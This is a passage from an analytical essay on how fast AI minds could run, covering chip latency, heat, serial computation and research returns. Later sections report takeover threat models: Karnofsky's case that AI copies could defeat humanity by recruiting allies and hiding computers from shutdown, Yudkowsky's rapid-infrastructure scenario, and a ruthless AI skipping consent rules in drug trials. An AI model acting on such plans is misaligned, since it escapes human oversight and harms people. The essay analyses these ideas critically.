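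If the rule held without limit, going from five times human speed to a million times would take a k of about 450, so a data centre that could otherwise do the work of a million people would still do the work of more than 2,000. But the rule ignores latency in the memory and network, and Steinhardt notes that it fails once those delays dominate. He estimates them at 1 to 2 microseconds for each multiplication, however small the blocks become.

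His own figures show roughly where that happens. Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, needs 160 multiplications in sequence per token. At 1.5 microseconds each, they take 0.24 milliseconds, which allows about 4,200 tokens a second. Steinhardt guessed that k² could reach at least 100, and multiplying his middle forecast by 100 also gives about 4,200. So on the networks he described, the trade can take a model to several hundred times human speed but not much further, because waiting for signals would then take up nearly all the time, and adding chips would not shorten the wait.

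### Modelled limits and measured speeds

A group at Nvidia has studied this limit in more detail. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, built a mathematical model of how fast various chips, existing and proposed, could produce text. In their model, the time for one token is either the time for the arithmetic or the time to read from memory, whichever is longer, plus the time the chips spend waiting for one another:

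time per token = max(arithmetic, memory reading) + synchronisation

The chips in a group have to synchronise because each holds only part of a table, and they must combine their partial results before any can continue. The study assumes three such exchanges in each layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds for a large group.

Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights in 126 layers, takes up about 385 gigabytes. If 128 chips each read 4 terabytes a second, they read the whole model in 0.75 milliseconds. The 378 exchanges between chips take another 0.57 milliseconds. The total is about 1.3 milliseconds per token, which fits the 776 tokens a second that Davies and colleagues report for short texts. Even with infinitely fast memory, the exchanges would limit the model to about 1,800 tokens a second. This is why Davies and colleagues find that the first doubling or two of memory speed helps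 a lot, but further increases help less and less unless synchronisation time also falls to about a microsecond or less.

The paper concludes that newer kinds of memory, or chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, could let models produce 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. To get past 10,000 tokens a second, developers would need to change the models by making them smaller, having them look back over less text, or finding ways to produce several tokens at once.

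The study also shows that the last gains in speed can sharply reduce total throughput. A group of 128 chips running Llama 3 405B can serve about 12,000 conversations at 28 tokens a second each, or 337,000 tokens a second in total. Serving one conversation alone, it produces 776 tokens a second. That 28-fold gain in speed cuts total throughput more than 400-fold, a far larger loss than Steinhardt's rule suggests. The model is already divided among the chips as finely as the study allows, so the operator can go faster only by serving fewer conversations at once. This saves little time because the chips still have to read all the weights. With a smaller Llama model of 70 billion weights, slowing down by 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, lets the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

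Actual chips fall short of these calculations. The Nvidia model assumes nearly perfect use of memory and leaves out delays caused by software. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured chips serving a single user with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4 reached about 81% of its maximum memory speed, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Predicting the H100's speed from its memory speed alone would overestimate it by a factor of three or more.

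Specialised hardware has nevertheless gone well beyond ordinary serving speeds. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer, which leaves room for a lot of fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how far such speeds might rise, cites a demonstration of a Cerebras system running a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second. This is one demonstration with a medium-sized model, but the speed is close to what large systems should manage according to the Nvidia study.

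The table puts these speeds on one scale, again taking human thought as five tokens a second.

| Case | Basis | Tokens per second | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in April 2023 | measured for Steinhardt | 8 | 1.6 |
| Large model, chips used efficiently | Erdil's estimate | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 3 405B on 128 chips | modelled by Davies and colleagues | 776 | 155 |
| Chinchilla on a cluster of A100s | Steinhardt's estimate | 1,400 | 280 |
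| Llama 70B on Cerebras hardware | demonstration | 1,500 | 300 |
| Large models with better memory | modelled by Davies and colleagues | 1,500–2,800 | 300–560 |
| Chinchilla, limited only by latency | from Steinhardt's figures | 4,200 | 840 |
| Million-fold mind | by definition | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Critch's weaker argument needed only a hundredfold speedup, and existing machines have passed that by this measure. But the measure favors the machines because it counts text, and a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. Small models are also much faster than large ones. When Steinhardt's colleague Lev McKinney timed a family of open models on a single A100, the smallest, with 70 million weights, produced about 530 tokens a second, and one with 12 billion produced 30. A developer can get more speed by using a worse model, so these figures are weak evidence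 of how fast a mind of human quality could run.

The fastest measured speed in the table is still more than 3,000 times too slow for the million-fold mind.

### Hardware built for one mind

All these systems are fairly general and can run different models. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ways to go faster by giving up that generality. Engineers could build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits, so that the chip never has to fetch them. They could train the model to fit the chip, merging its layers into a single network of logic gates with a shorter path from input to output. They could run the circuits at much higher clock speeds while immersed in coolant, or replace electronics with light. The model itself could use a larger vocabulary and write a whole program in a few tokens.

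By the essay's guess, all this together could cut the time to write a small program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. That would be 150 times the Cerebras speed, or perhaps 45,000 times human speed. The essay gives no calculation for this guess, and much of the gain would come from writing fewer tokens rather than producing each one faster. A machine with fixed weights would also be unable to learn by changing them, and its owner would have to replace the chip to update the model.

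An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil with a more definite proposal. He argued that chips are slow partly because they reuse a limited number of arithmetic units for billions of weights, whereas every connection in the brain has its own synapse. A machine could likewise have a separate multiply-and-add unit for each weight. He took the brain's effective clock to be about 1,000 ticks a second and an H100's to be 1.755 billion, and concluded that such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain.

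He calculated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. Chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the figure is probably closer to 620,000. That is an enormous amount for one model, though not impossible for an industry that makes AI chips by the million.

His estimate of speed is too optimistic because it gives each layer only about ten clock ticks, most of them for passing signals along. A layer also has to add up thousands of products to get each of its results. With unlimited hardware, it can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, which takes 15 rounds for about 30,000 products. Doing this twice in a layer would take 30 rounds of addition, plus the multiplying itself, and a million-fold speedup allows 2 nanoseconds for all of it. That leaves roughly 60 picoseconds (thousandths of a nanosecond)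 for each round. A logic gate in a modern chip switches in around 10 picoseconds, so each addition could pass through about six gates. That is very few, but designers might manage it with low-precision numbers, so the number of steps alone does not rule out a million-fold speedup. However, this calculation leaves no time for signals to travel.

### Distance and heat

Erdil answered the engineer with an argument about distance. He assumed that a machine with the capacity of a brain would need 10^15 arithmetic units, one for each synapse by a high estimate. At the density of an H100, the machine would cover about 2 square kilometres, and light would take several microseconds to cross it. The engineer replied that nobody would build it as a single chip. Thousands of chips could pass results to one another along optical links, each starting new work as soon as it finished the old. This would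 raise throughput by keeping all the chips busy, but it would not reduce the time per token because, as Erdil pointed out, each token still has to travel the whole route before the next one can start.

Signals would travel less far than the machine's full width, because each layer exchanges them only within itself and with its neighbours. If 100 layers shared the 2 square kilometres equally, each would fill a square about 140 metres wide. Each multiplication has to spread its inputs across that square and then collect the results, so a layer with two multiplications needs about four crossings. At the speed of light, the crossings for one token through all 100 layers would take 190 microseconds, which would limit the machine to about a thousand times human speed.

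The engineer's machine for a 175-billion-weight model is much smaller. A layer would need about 6 square metres of silicon. If this were laid out as a square 2.5 metres wide, the time signals take to cross it would limit the speedup to around 60,000. To do better, engineers would have to stack the chips. If each chip took up a millimetre of height, a layer would fit into a cube 18 centimetres wide, and light could make all the crossings fast enough for a speedup of 800,000. The arithmetic also takes time, which might halve that figure. Signals in cable travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, and those in long wires on a chip are slower.

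The brain has the same problem, with much slower signals. Its fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, and a cable carries them about two million times faster. Signals could therefore cross a machine the size of a brain two million times faster than they cross the brain, but they would cross one a hundred times as wide only 20,000 times faster. Even wafer-scale chips are too large by this standard. According to *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, the chip in the Cerebras CS-1 covers 46,225 square millimetres, against 826 for an A100. That makes it 21.5 centimetres wide. If a single layer filled it, four crossings at the speed of light would take almost 3 nanoseconds, and the million-fold mind has only 2 nanoseconds for them.

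A compact machine is harder to cool. At the H100's energy use per operation, a 175-billion-weight model producing five million tokens a second would give off about 1.2 megawatts. With each of the 100 layers in its own 6-litre cube, that is 12 kilowatts per cube, which water flowing between the chips could probably carry away. But if human-quality thought takes as much arithmetic as Erdil attributes to the brain, each layer would give off 7 megawatts. Cooling one cube would then take more than 30 litres of water a second, even if the water warmed by 50 degrees. The cube would produce about ten times as much heat per litre as the core of a nuclear reactor. The silicon for that much arithmetic would not fit in 6 litres anyway, and spreading it out would bring back the delays.

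More efficient chips would reduce the heat. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, and an H100 uses about 240 million times that much for each arithmetic operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that, but still very large. No known law of physics rules out a machine that does a brain's arithmetic a million times faster in a small enough space. But the machine would need chips hundreds of times more efficient and far denser than an H100, stacked in three dimensions, and engineers do not know how to make them.

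Speedups in the thousands or tens of thousands, including the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares use, are much easier to defend. At 10,000 times human speed, each layer of the network would have 200 nanoseconds to finish its computation, long enough for light to travel 60 metres. A machine with a separate unit for each of 175 billion weights could run that fast with its chips laid flat and water-cooled. The engineer who proposed it did not expect anyone to build it, because an owner would earn more by using the same chips to serve many customers at lower speed. It would be worth building only for a problem where one very fast chain of thought was worth more than thousands of slower ones.

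## One fast mind or a million ordinary ones

An owner with enough chips to run one mind at a million times human speed could instead run a million minds at human speed, and distance and heat would be much smaller problems. Both arrangements would do the same total amount of thinking in any period, but the fast mind would get much further through a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

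| Calendar time | Total thought, either way | Longest chain, fast mind | Longest chain, ordinary minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 1 year | 1 year | 32 seconds |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 114 years | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 1 million years | 1 million years | 1 year |

A million people can easily check a million short sums in half a minute each, but that is barely enough time for each of them to read the question if the task is a proof that takes a year of connected reasoning.

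### Taking turns

One fast machine can do the work of many slow ones by doing a little of each one's work in turn, which is how an ordinary computer runs dozens of programs on a few processors. Suppose a million-fold machine holds the memories of a million people. It runs the first person for one subjective day, which takes 86 milliseconds, then stores the result and loads the second. After one calendar day it has run everyone for one subjective day, so to anyone outside they seem to live at ordinary speed. They can exchange letters before the next round.

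A million ordinary people cannot imitate one fast mind in the same way when each step of a task depends on the one before. They could halve the time by guessing if the result at the halfway point had only a million possible forms, because each person could assume a different one and start on the second half immediately. But a million possibilities correspond to only 20 yes-or-no answers, and a half-finished proof or design contains far more information than that. Each further yes-or-no answer doubles the number of people needed.

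The machine running the mind has this advantage more than the mind itself does. The mind in the thought experiment has one human memory and one set of habits. Given a million years, it could try many approaches one after another, but it would have the same blind spots each time. To replace a million different people, the machine would have to store a separate mind for each of them.

Storing a mind is probably cheap, judging by the work of Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a future society of emulated human minds. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes his reasoning about their costs. A mind running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, at about twice the price, but no more memory. Slowing a mind down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson estimated that this happens at about a ten-billionth of human speed,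 with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. By the middle estimate, a mind running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

The same figures imply that at human speed memory accounts for about a ten-billionth of the cost, or a millionth at the top of Hanson's range. A million-fold machine could therefore store a million people at almost no extra cost. Moving their memories in and out would be harder, since reading memory already slows today's chips, though giving each person a longer turn on the machine would mean fewer swaps. Hanson's rule implies that one million-fold mind costs about as much as a million ordinary ones. On real hardware the fast mind would cost more, because chips near their top speed lose a large share of their total output for each further gain in speed.

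### Work that cannot be shared out

How much the asymmetry matters depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. Computer scientists make this question precise with the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors working together can solve in very few rounds. For a problem of size N, the number of processors may grow as a power of N, but the number of rounds may grow only as a power of the logarithm of N. For example, processors can sum a list by repeatedly adding pairs, which takes 20 rounds for a million numbers and 21 for two million.

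P is the class of problems that a single processor can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of N. Every problem in NC is also in P, but nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC. The most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. Every problem in P can be translated into any one of these, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for all of P. The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates, given the circuit and its input. Each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones, so the obvious method is to work through them in order, and no one has found a way to skip most of them. Most researchers believe no general shortcut exists, but no one has proved it.

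In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) assume this belief is correct and argue that much of what people want from AI is inherently serial. They use a class called TC, which contains the same problems as NC. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of on-or-off cells in which eight simple rules set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so predicting a cell a million steps later is as hard as running an arbitrary program for that long. Billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can also be arranged to act as a computer, so predicting exactly where they end up is equally hard. Liu and colleagues think mathematical reasoning is probably serial too, since even a school problem may need several calculations, each using the result of the one before.

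Liu and colleagues start their argument about present models from the fixed number of layers. One pass through a language model performs the same number of consecutive steps however long the question is, and widening the layers adds none. The model gets more steps by writing out its reasoning, because each token takes another pass. They also consider diffusion models, which make a picture or text by refining random noise over many consecutive rounds. They prove that extra rounds do not let a well-trained diffusion model solve problems that a network of fixed depth cannot, provided that the answers do not become more complex as the problems grow. In practice, some text diffusion models also do about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

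The paper goes too far in calling single-pass models "provably incapable" of solving serial problems in general. The proof limits what a fixed number of layers can compute, but the conclusion also assumes, without proof, that serial problems lie beyond that limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge two other gaps. A problem can be serial in the worst case and still have a parallel method that covers most cases in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough, just as engineers can design a wing without knowing where every molecule of air will go.

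Extra workers can still speed up an inherently serial computation. Suppose a million people and one million-fold mind each calculate a million rows of Rule 110 by hand, and an ordinary person takes a second per cell. If each row has a million cells, the whole crowd can work on each row, and both sides finish in 11.6 days. If each row has only a thousand cells, only a thousand people can work at a time, so the crowd still takes 11.6 days, while the fast mind takes 17 minutes.

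A standard result about parallel computing gives the general rule. If a job has W steps in total and its longest chain has D steps, then p workers who can communicate freely need at most

W/p + D

units of time, where one unit is the time an ordinary worker takes for one step. A single mind that is p times faster needs W/p. The average number of steps that workers can do at once is W/D, which is the width of the job. The fast mind therefore finishes at most 1 + p/width times sooner. When p is a million, that is at most twice as soon on a job with room for a million people, and about a thousand times as soon on a job with room for a thousand.

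Some hard problems split easily into parts that many people can work on at once. A million people can divide up the possible solutions to a puzzle, for example, and check as many as the fast mind can in the same time. As Liu and colleagues say, these problems are hard because they take an enormous amount of computation in total, and doing it in sequence gives no advantage.

### Returns to more researchers

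Nobody can count the sequential steps in a science as they can in a circuit, but history gives some idea of how many there are. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses "serial causal depth" to mean the number of events that have to happen one after another. For example, inventors could not have developed the jet aircraft at the same time as the first internal combustion engine. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have hired many more researchers, but it did not double their number to produce new chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that the company expected its best future ideas to depend on discoveries it had yet to make. One reader of his draft pointed out that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries by others.

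Economists use a research production function to describe how adding researchers affects the rate of progress. In its simplest form, the rate is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) measures how well they work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, and making it a thousand times faster takes a million times as many. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes" because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

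Speed avoids this loss. A laboratory whose staff all think a million times faster still duplicates as much work, but it does a year's work every 32 seconds. Its rate of progress rises a millionfold, whatever λ is, as long as nothing else limits it. With λ at 0.5, achieving the same gain by hiring would take a trillion times as many staff. Experiments would usually slow progress in both cases.

The result is very sensitive to λ, and published values differ widely.

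| λ | Gain from a million times as many researchers | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | average of published estimates, Sequeira and Neves |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | illustration |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | assumption of Davidson and Houlden |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | value used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | no loss from working in parallel |

The lowest value has the most data behind it. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, though the studies' results varied widely and there was some sign of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, which is the measure that matters for adding minds, so 0.2 is probably too low here. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software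 intelligence explosion be?*, chose 0.6 for a model of AI progress but say they know of no good evidence about the true value.

Good evidence is scarce because past growth has two possible explanations. If a field adds researchers and its progress barely speeds up, the researchers may be duplicating one another's work, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate of β, an exponent for how quickly ideas become harder to find, based on American data from 1930 to 2015. The estimate was 3.1, assuming that adding researchers caused no duplication (λ = 1). The revised figure is 2.4 with a λ of 0.75, which allows for some duplication. Both pairs of values fit the same history, but they lead to very different predictions about what would happen if a million researchers appeared overnight.

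The raw data are also poor. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the available methods, calls the task "riddled with difficulties". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* used the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Its estimates of the overall returns to software research were so uncertain that they fell on both sides of the threshold for automated research to keep accelerating.

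Even a λ estimated correctly from much smaller changes might not apply to a million-fold increase. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that L^λ must stop working at some point, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. He points out that adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and that better tools would raise this limit but would also take research to invent.

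Trammell suggests measuring this directly by giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and comparing their progress after a fixed time. All the groups would start with the same knowledge, so the comparison would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

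### Coordination and variety

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against the general public. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky uses the game as evidence that human minds combine poorly. But he also thinks the team played far better than its best member could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. The game was not a fair test of what many minds can do together, because most of the voters were weak players and Kasparov was reading their discussions.

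A million researchers would have to spend part of their time keeping each other informed. If each wrote one 20-word sentence a day for the others, reading one day's sentences at 238 words a minute would take 175 eight-hour days. In practice people rely on summaries and managers, and many useful results never reach the person who needs them. The fast mind has no colleagues to brief, but if its memory were like a human's, it would have to spend time looking up what it thought a few subjective centuries earlier.

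Copies of an AI would avoid some of the difficulties people have in learning and working together. Yudkowsky points out that every human scientist needs years of schooling and has to explain ideas in speech, whereas a program can be copied with its skills intact. The public team would have been much stronger if it could have copied its best player's skill to every member. Trammell expects coordination to get a large one-time improvement when machines replace human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results in full. He does not think this would remove the ceiling altogether.

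Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a design. If ten reviewers make their errors independently, the chance that they all miss it is about six in a million. If they are copies with the same blind spot, it could still be 30%. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A million identical copies would have the same narrow outlook as the fast mind, without its speed. Developers can vary the copies' instructions and training. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, but he considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today.

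A million people with different educations and opinions would have an advantage over the fast mind when nobody knows which approach will work. One of them may already have tried something similar, or may have a strange idea that turns out to be right. The fast mind has time to consider strange ideas, but it may never take the right one seriously.

Parallel minds can also be in many places at once. The fast mind has to be compact, and a light-speed signal from it to a machine 1,000 kilometres away and back would take nearly two subjective hours. A million separate minds can run on whatever hardware is available near the people and equipment they work with. Destroying one of their buildings would stop only the minds inside, whereas a single power cut could stop the fast mind. Someone could restart it later from a stored copy, but it would lose 114 years of thinking for every calendar hour offline.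 Ordinary minds can also share hardware efficiently and use cheaper chips, so they would be the better purchase for most customers.

### Takeover by numbers, and mixtures of copies and speed

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that numbers alone could make AI dangerous. Training a model takes far more computation than running it for a short time. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. He thought that copies sharing an aim that conflicted with ours could defeat humanity, even if none was cleverer or faster than a capable person. They could earn money, recruit human allies and set up computers where nobody would shut them down.

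The number of copies depends on how much computing power each mind is assumed to need. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company whose computers perform 10^21 operations a second. If a human-level AI needs 10^15, a common estimate for the brain, the company could run a million at once. If it needs a hundred times as much, the same computers could run only 10,000.

Karnofsky's argument does not need the hardware for a million-fold mind. It also relies less on λ than a forecast about research does, because much of what his copies would do, such as running businesses or talking to possible allies, consists of separate jobs they could do at the same time. But the copies would have to keep a shared plan secret while exchanging many messages, and they would live through each week at the same pace as the people trying to stop them. After a setback, they would have only one night to plan before people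 returned to work, however many copies there were, whereas a fast mind could do years of planning in that night.

Forecasters usually assume a mixture of speed and numbers. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Davidson and Houlden report that it considered an AI company replacing each of its researchers with 30 copies of an AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thought going into its research. *AI 2027* estimated from interviews with AI researchers that software progress would be about 21 times faster.

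In Davidson and Houlden's own model, progress becomes 15 times faster. They assume that computing power for experiments stays the same, so the rate of progress rises only with the square root of the amount of thought, even when none of it is duplicated. Thinking 30 times faster therefore speeds up progress 5.5 times, while running 30 times as many copies speeds it up only 2.8 times, because λ reduces the gain further to account for duplicated work. The same formula gives the results for other ways of dividing the 900-fold increase between speed and copies.

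| Copies per researcher | Speed of each | Gain in the rate of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 |

In this model, a company should choose speed over copies whenever they cost the same. If reaching a speed of 900 meant giving up three quarters of its total thought, the company would have one researcher at that speed for every four it had before. The gain would fall from 30 to about 20, which is still better than the even mixture. For a factor of a million, the formula gives a gain of 1,000 for speed and 63 for copies, but no one has evidence that it holds that far.

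Better software may mostly increase the number of AIs rather than their speed, although the model treats the two as a free choice. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a company with a million-fold increase in effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, might be able to run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times faster and considerably more capable. Starting from 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed, that would give 30 million at 120 times human speed, each experiencing a subjective year about every three days.

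## How waiting on the outside world limits a fast mind

A clinical trial that takes three years would still take three years if the 30 million AIs in Greenblatt's guess were running it. At 120 times human speed, 360 subjective years would pass for each of them before the result came in. How much such delays matter depends on what share of the task's time is spent waiting.

Suppose a project takes ten years at human speed, with nine years of thinking and one of waiting. A mind ten times faster finishes it in 1.9 years, a mind a hundred times faster in 1.09 years, and a mind a million times faster in one year and about five minutes. A speedup shortens only the thinking. A speedup factor of s saves 1 − 1/s of the thinking time, so a factor of ten saves 90% of it and a factor of a hundred saves 99%. The table gives the total time for ten-year projects with different waiting shares.

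| Waiting share | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.09 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 1.09 years | 73 days | 37 days |
| 0.1% | 1.01 years | 40 days | 3.7 days |
| One millionth | 1 year | 37 days | 11 minutes |

If 10% of the task is waiting, the million-fold mind finishes only about a month before the hundredfold one. The gap is large only on tasks with almost no waiting.

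Most projects alternate between thinking and waiting. Someone has an idea, tries it, looks at the result and thinks again. If there are n rounds, each with a thinking time t at human speed and a wait w, the project takes

n × (t/s + w)

For a very fast mind, t/s is close to zero, so the total time is about n × w. The mind can then finish sooner only by using fewer rounds or shortening each wait. Much of the disagreement about fast minds is about how far n and w can fall.

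### Thinkism and the limits of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that a mind has to run experiments, build prototypes and fail before its thoughts lead to results, and that the time this takes will often limit its progress. He says achieving immortality, for example, would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so finding out whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long, which is two to three million subjective years for a mind running a million times faster than a human.

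Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, and even to ask questions that no person would ask, but he argues against expecting a flood of discoveries within hours or days of the first superhuman machine. Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions for which he sees no evidence, including the idea that exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems. But he does not measure the share of research time spent waiting either, and research on ageing is close to the worst case for a fast mind.

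*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a more detailed list of limits, with five factors that could run short when intelligence is plentiful. The essay is by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models. He imagines millions of AIs, each cleverer than a Nobel laureate and 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and considers what they could achieve in five to ten years. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, because hiring more pilots does little good if there are no planes.

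| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Effect on a fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | It has to wait for each result |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have more theories than measurements to test them | It has to wait for a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | It can predict only slightly further ahead |
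| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials | It has to wait, or break the rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No way round |

The fourth factor limits a dangerous mind less. Amodei says that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people to save time, and that an AI without such scruples raises the question of risk again. A mind willing to test drugs on people without permission could skip years of paperwork, though it would still have to wait for their bodies to respond. The same task can therefore have a smaller waiting share for a ruthless mind than for an honest one.

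Amodei thinks that, despite these limits, the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often if there were more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Much of that delay was apparently thinking time. This example is chosen in hindsight, though, and looking for discoveries that came late misses those that had to wait for a new instrument. Amodei's tenfold gain also comes partly from pursuing many independent discoveries at once, so no single project has to finish ten times sooner.

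Epoch AI, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, attributes about half of productivity growth to capital deepening (giving each worker more machines and buildings) and only about a tenth to private research. Much of that research may need laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. On these figures, if all of a country's scientists began to think a million times faster, most of its growth would still depend on building things at the old pace, unless the scientists also found faster ways to build.

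### What a fast mind cannot predict

A mind that could predict an experiment's result would not have to wait for it. In a chaotic system, it could predict only a short time ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, in which three objects such as stars move under one another's gravity. He expects even an extremely powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.

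A simplified example from weather forecasting shows how a lack of measurements can limit a fast mind. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and forecasters get a million times as much computing power. Halving the distance between the points in their simulation takes 16 times as much computation, because there are twice as many points in each of three dimensions and twice as many steps in time. A million is about 16 to the fifth power, so they can halve the distance five times. If each halving also halves the error at the start, it adds two days of useful forecast, for a total of ten. They would gain less in practice, because they would also need far more weather stations to measure the starting conditions that precisely, and faster thinking can't replace those measurements.

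Speed is more useful for controlling an unstable system than for predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a person's palm will fall, but the person can keep it upright by moving her hand whenever it starts to tip. A fast mind could do the same with a system that moves far too quickly for a person to control, if the motors it used could keep up.

Plans that involve large numbers of people may be hard to predict for similar reasons. Amodei suspects that the economy is a little like a chaotic system, too complex to manage from the centre. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagreed when he read a draft, arguing that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to know enough about their customers to outdo any decentralised process. If he is right, the economy looks unpredictable partly because planners have lacked data, and a fast mind with access to that data could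 do better than Amodei expects.

### Fewer experiments and faster tools

Good planning can greatly reduce the number of rounds of testing. Suppose a chemist has a million samples, knows that exactly one contains a certain enzyme, and has a test that takes a day. Testing one sample a day would take nearly 1,400 years on average. If she mixes half the samples together and tests the mixture, she can rule out half of them in one day, and by repeating this with the remaining samples she can find the right one in 20 days. With more thought, she can do it in one. She gives each sample a number written as 20 ones and zeros, and makes 20 mixtures. The first contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests them all on the same day, and each result gives one digit of the number of the sample she wants, 1 if positive and 0 if negative.

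An ordinary mind with a subjective century to prepare could find many plans like this, but even the best plan needs at least one round. The chemist needed only one because she knew in advance what every possible result would mean. When a result raises a question that nobody had thought of, another round is needed, and this happens often in a new field.

The mind could also shorten each wait. Amodei suggests that AI might invent ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. The mind could instead replace an experiment with a simulation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and much less in particle physics and drug development.

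Simulation has two limits of its own. It runs on computers of ordinary speed, so the mind would still have to wait for the answer, as the mind Cannell imagined did. It also has to be accurate, which usually requires knowledge from earlier experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has saved biologists many measurements, but its developers trained it on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring.

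A fast mind might therefore improve its tools first. Amodei expects intelligence to run into all these limits at first and then increasingly find ways around them, although physical laws will remain. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a much faster version of this, which he called rapid infrastructure. In his scenario, an AI orders custom biological molecules from commercial laboratories, gets someone to combine them, and uses the product to build better and better molecular machines until it can manufacture things at a pace that matches its thinking. He thought this might take about a week.

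Several steps in the scenario are unproved. Nobody has shown that thought alone can predict how a set of newly designed molecules will behave together. AlphaFold has made the shapes of proteins much easier to predict, but shape is only part of that problem. Nobody has shown that the general-purpose molecular machines at the end of the scenario are possible either, or that suppliers and helpers would cooperate without asking questions. The timetable also depends on almost everything working the first time. If each correction meant another three-day delivery, a hundred corrections would take ten months.

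Yudkowsky described one possible route, and a smarter mind might find another. That possibility is a fair reason for caution, but we can't infer from it how long the other route would take.

### The speed explosion

If the most useful fast tool is a faster computer, the mind could work on its own hardware. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described where this might lead in 1985, and the philosopher David Chalmers later called it a speed explosion. Suppose that machines as fast as people take two years to design computers that are twice as fast. Machines running on the new computers do the next two years' worth of design in one calendar year, and the generation after that takes six months. The total time is

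2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

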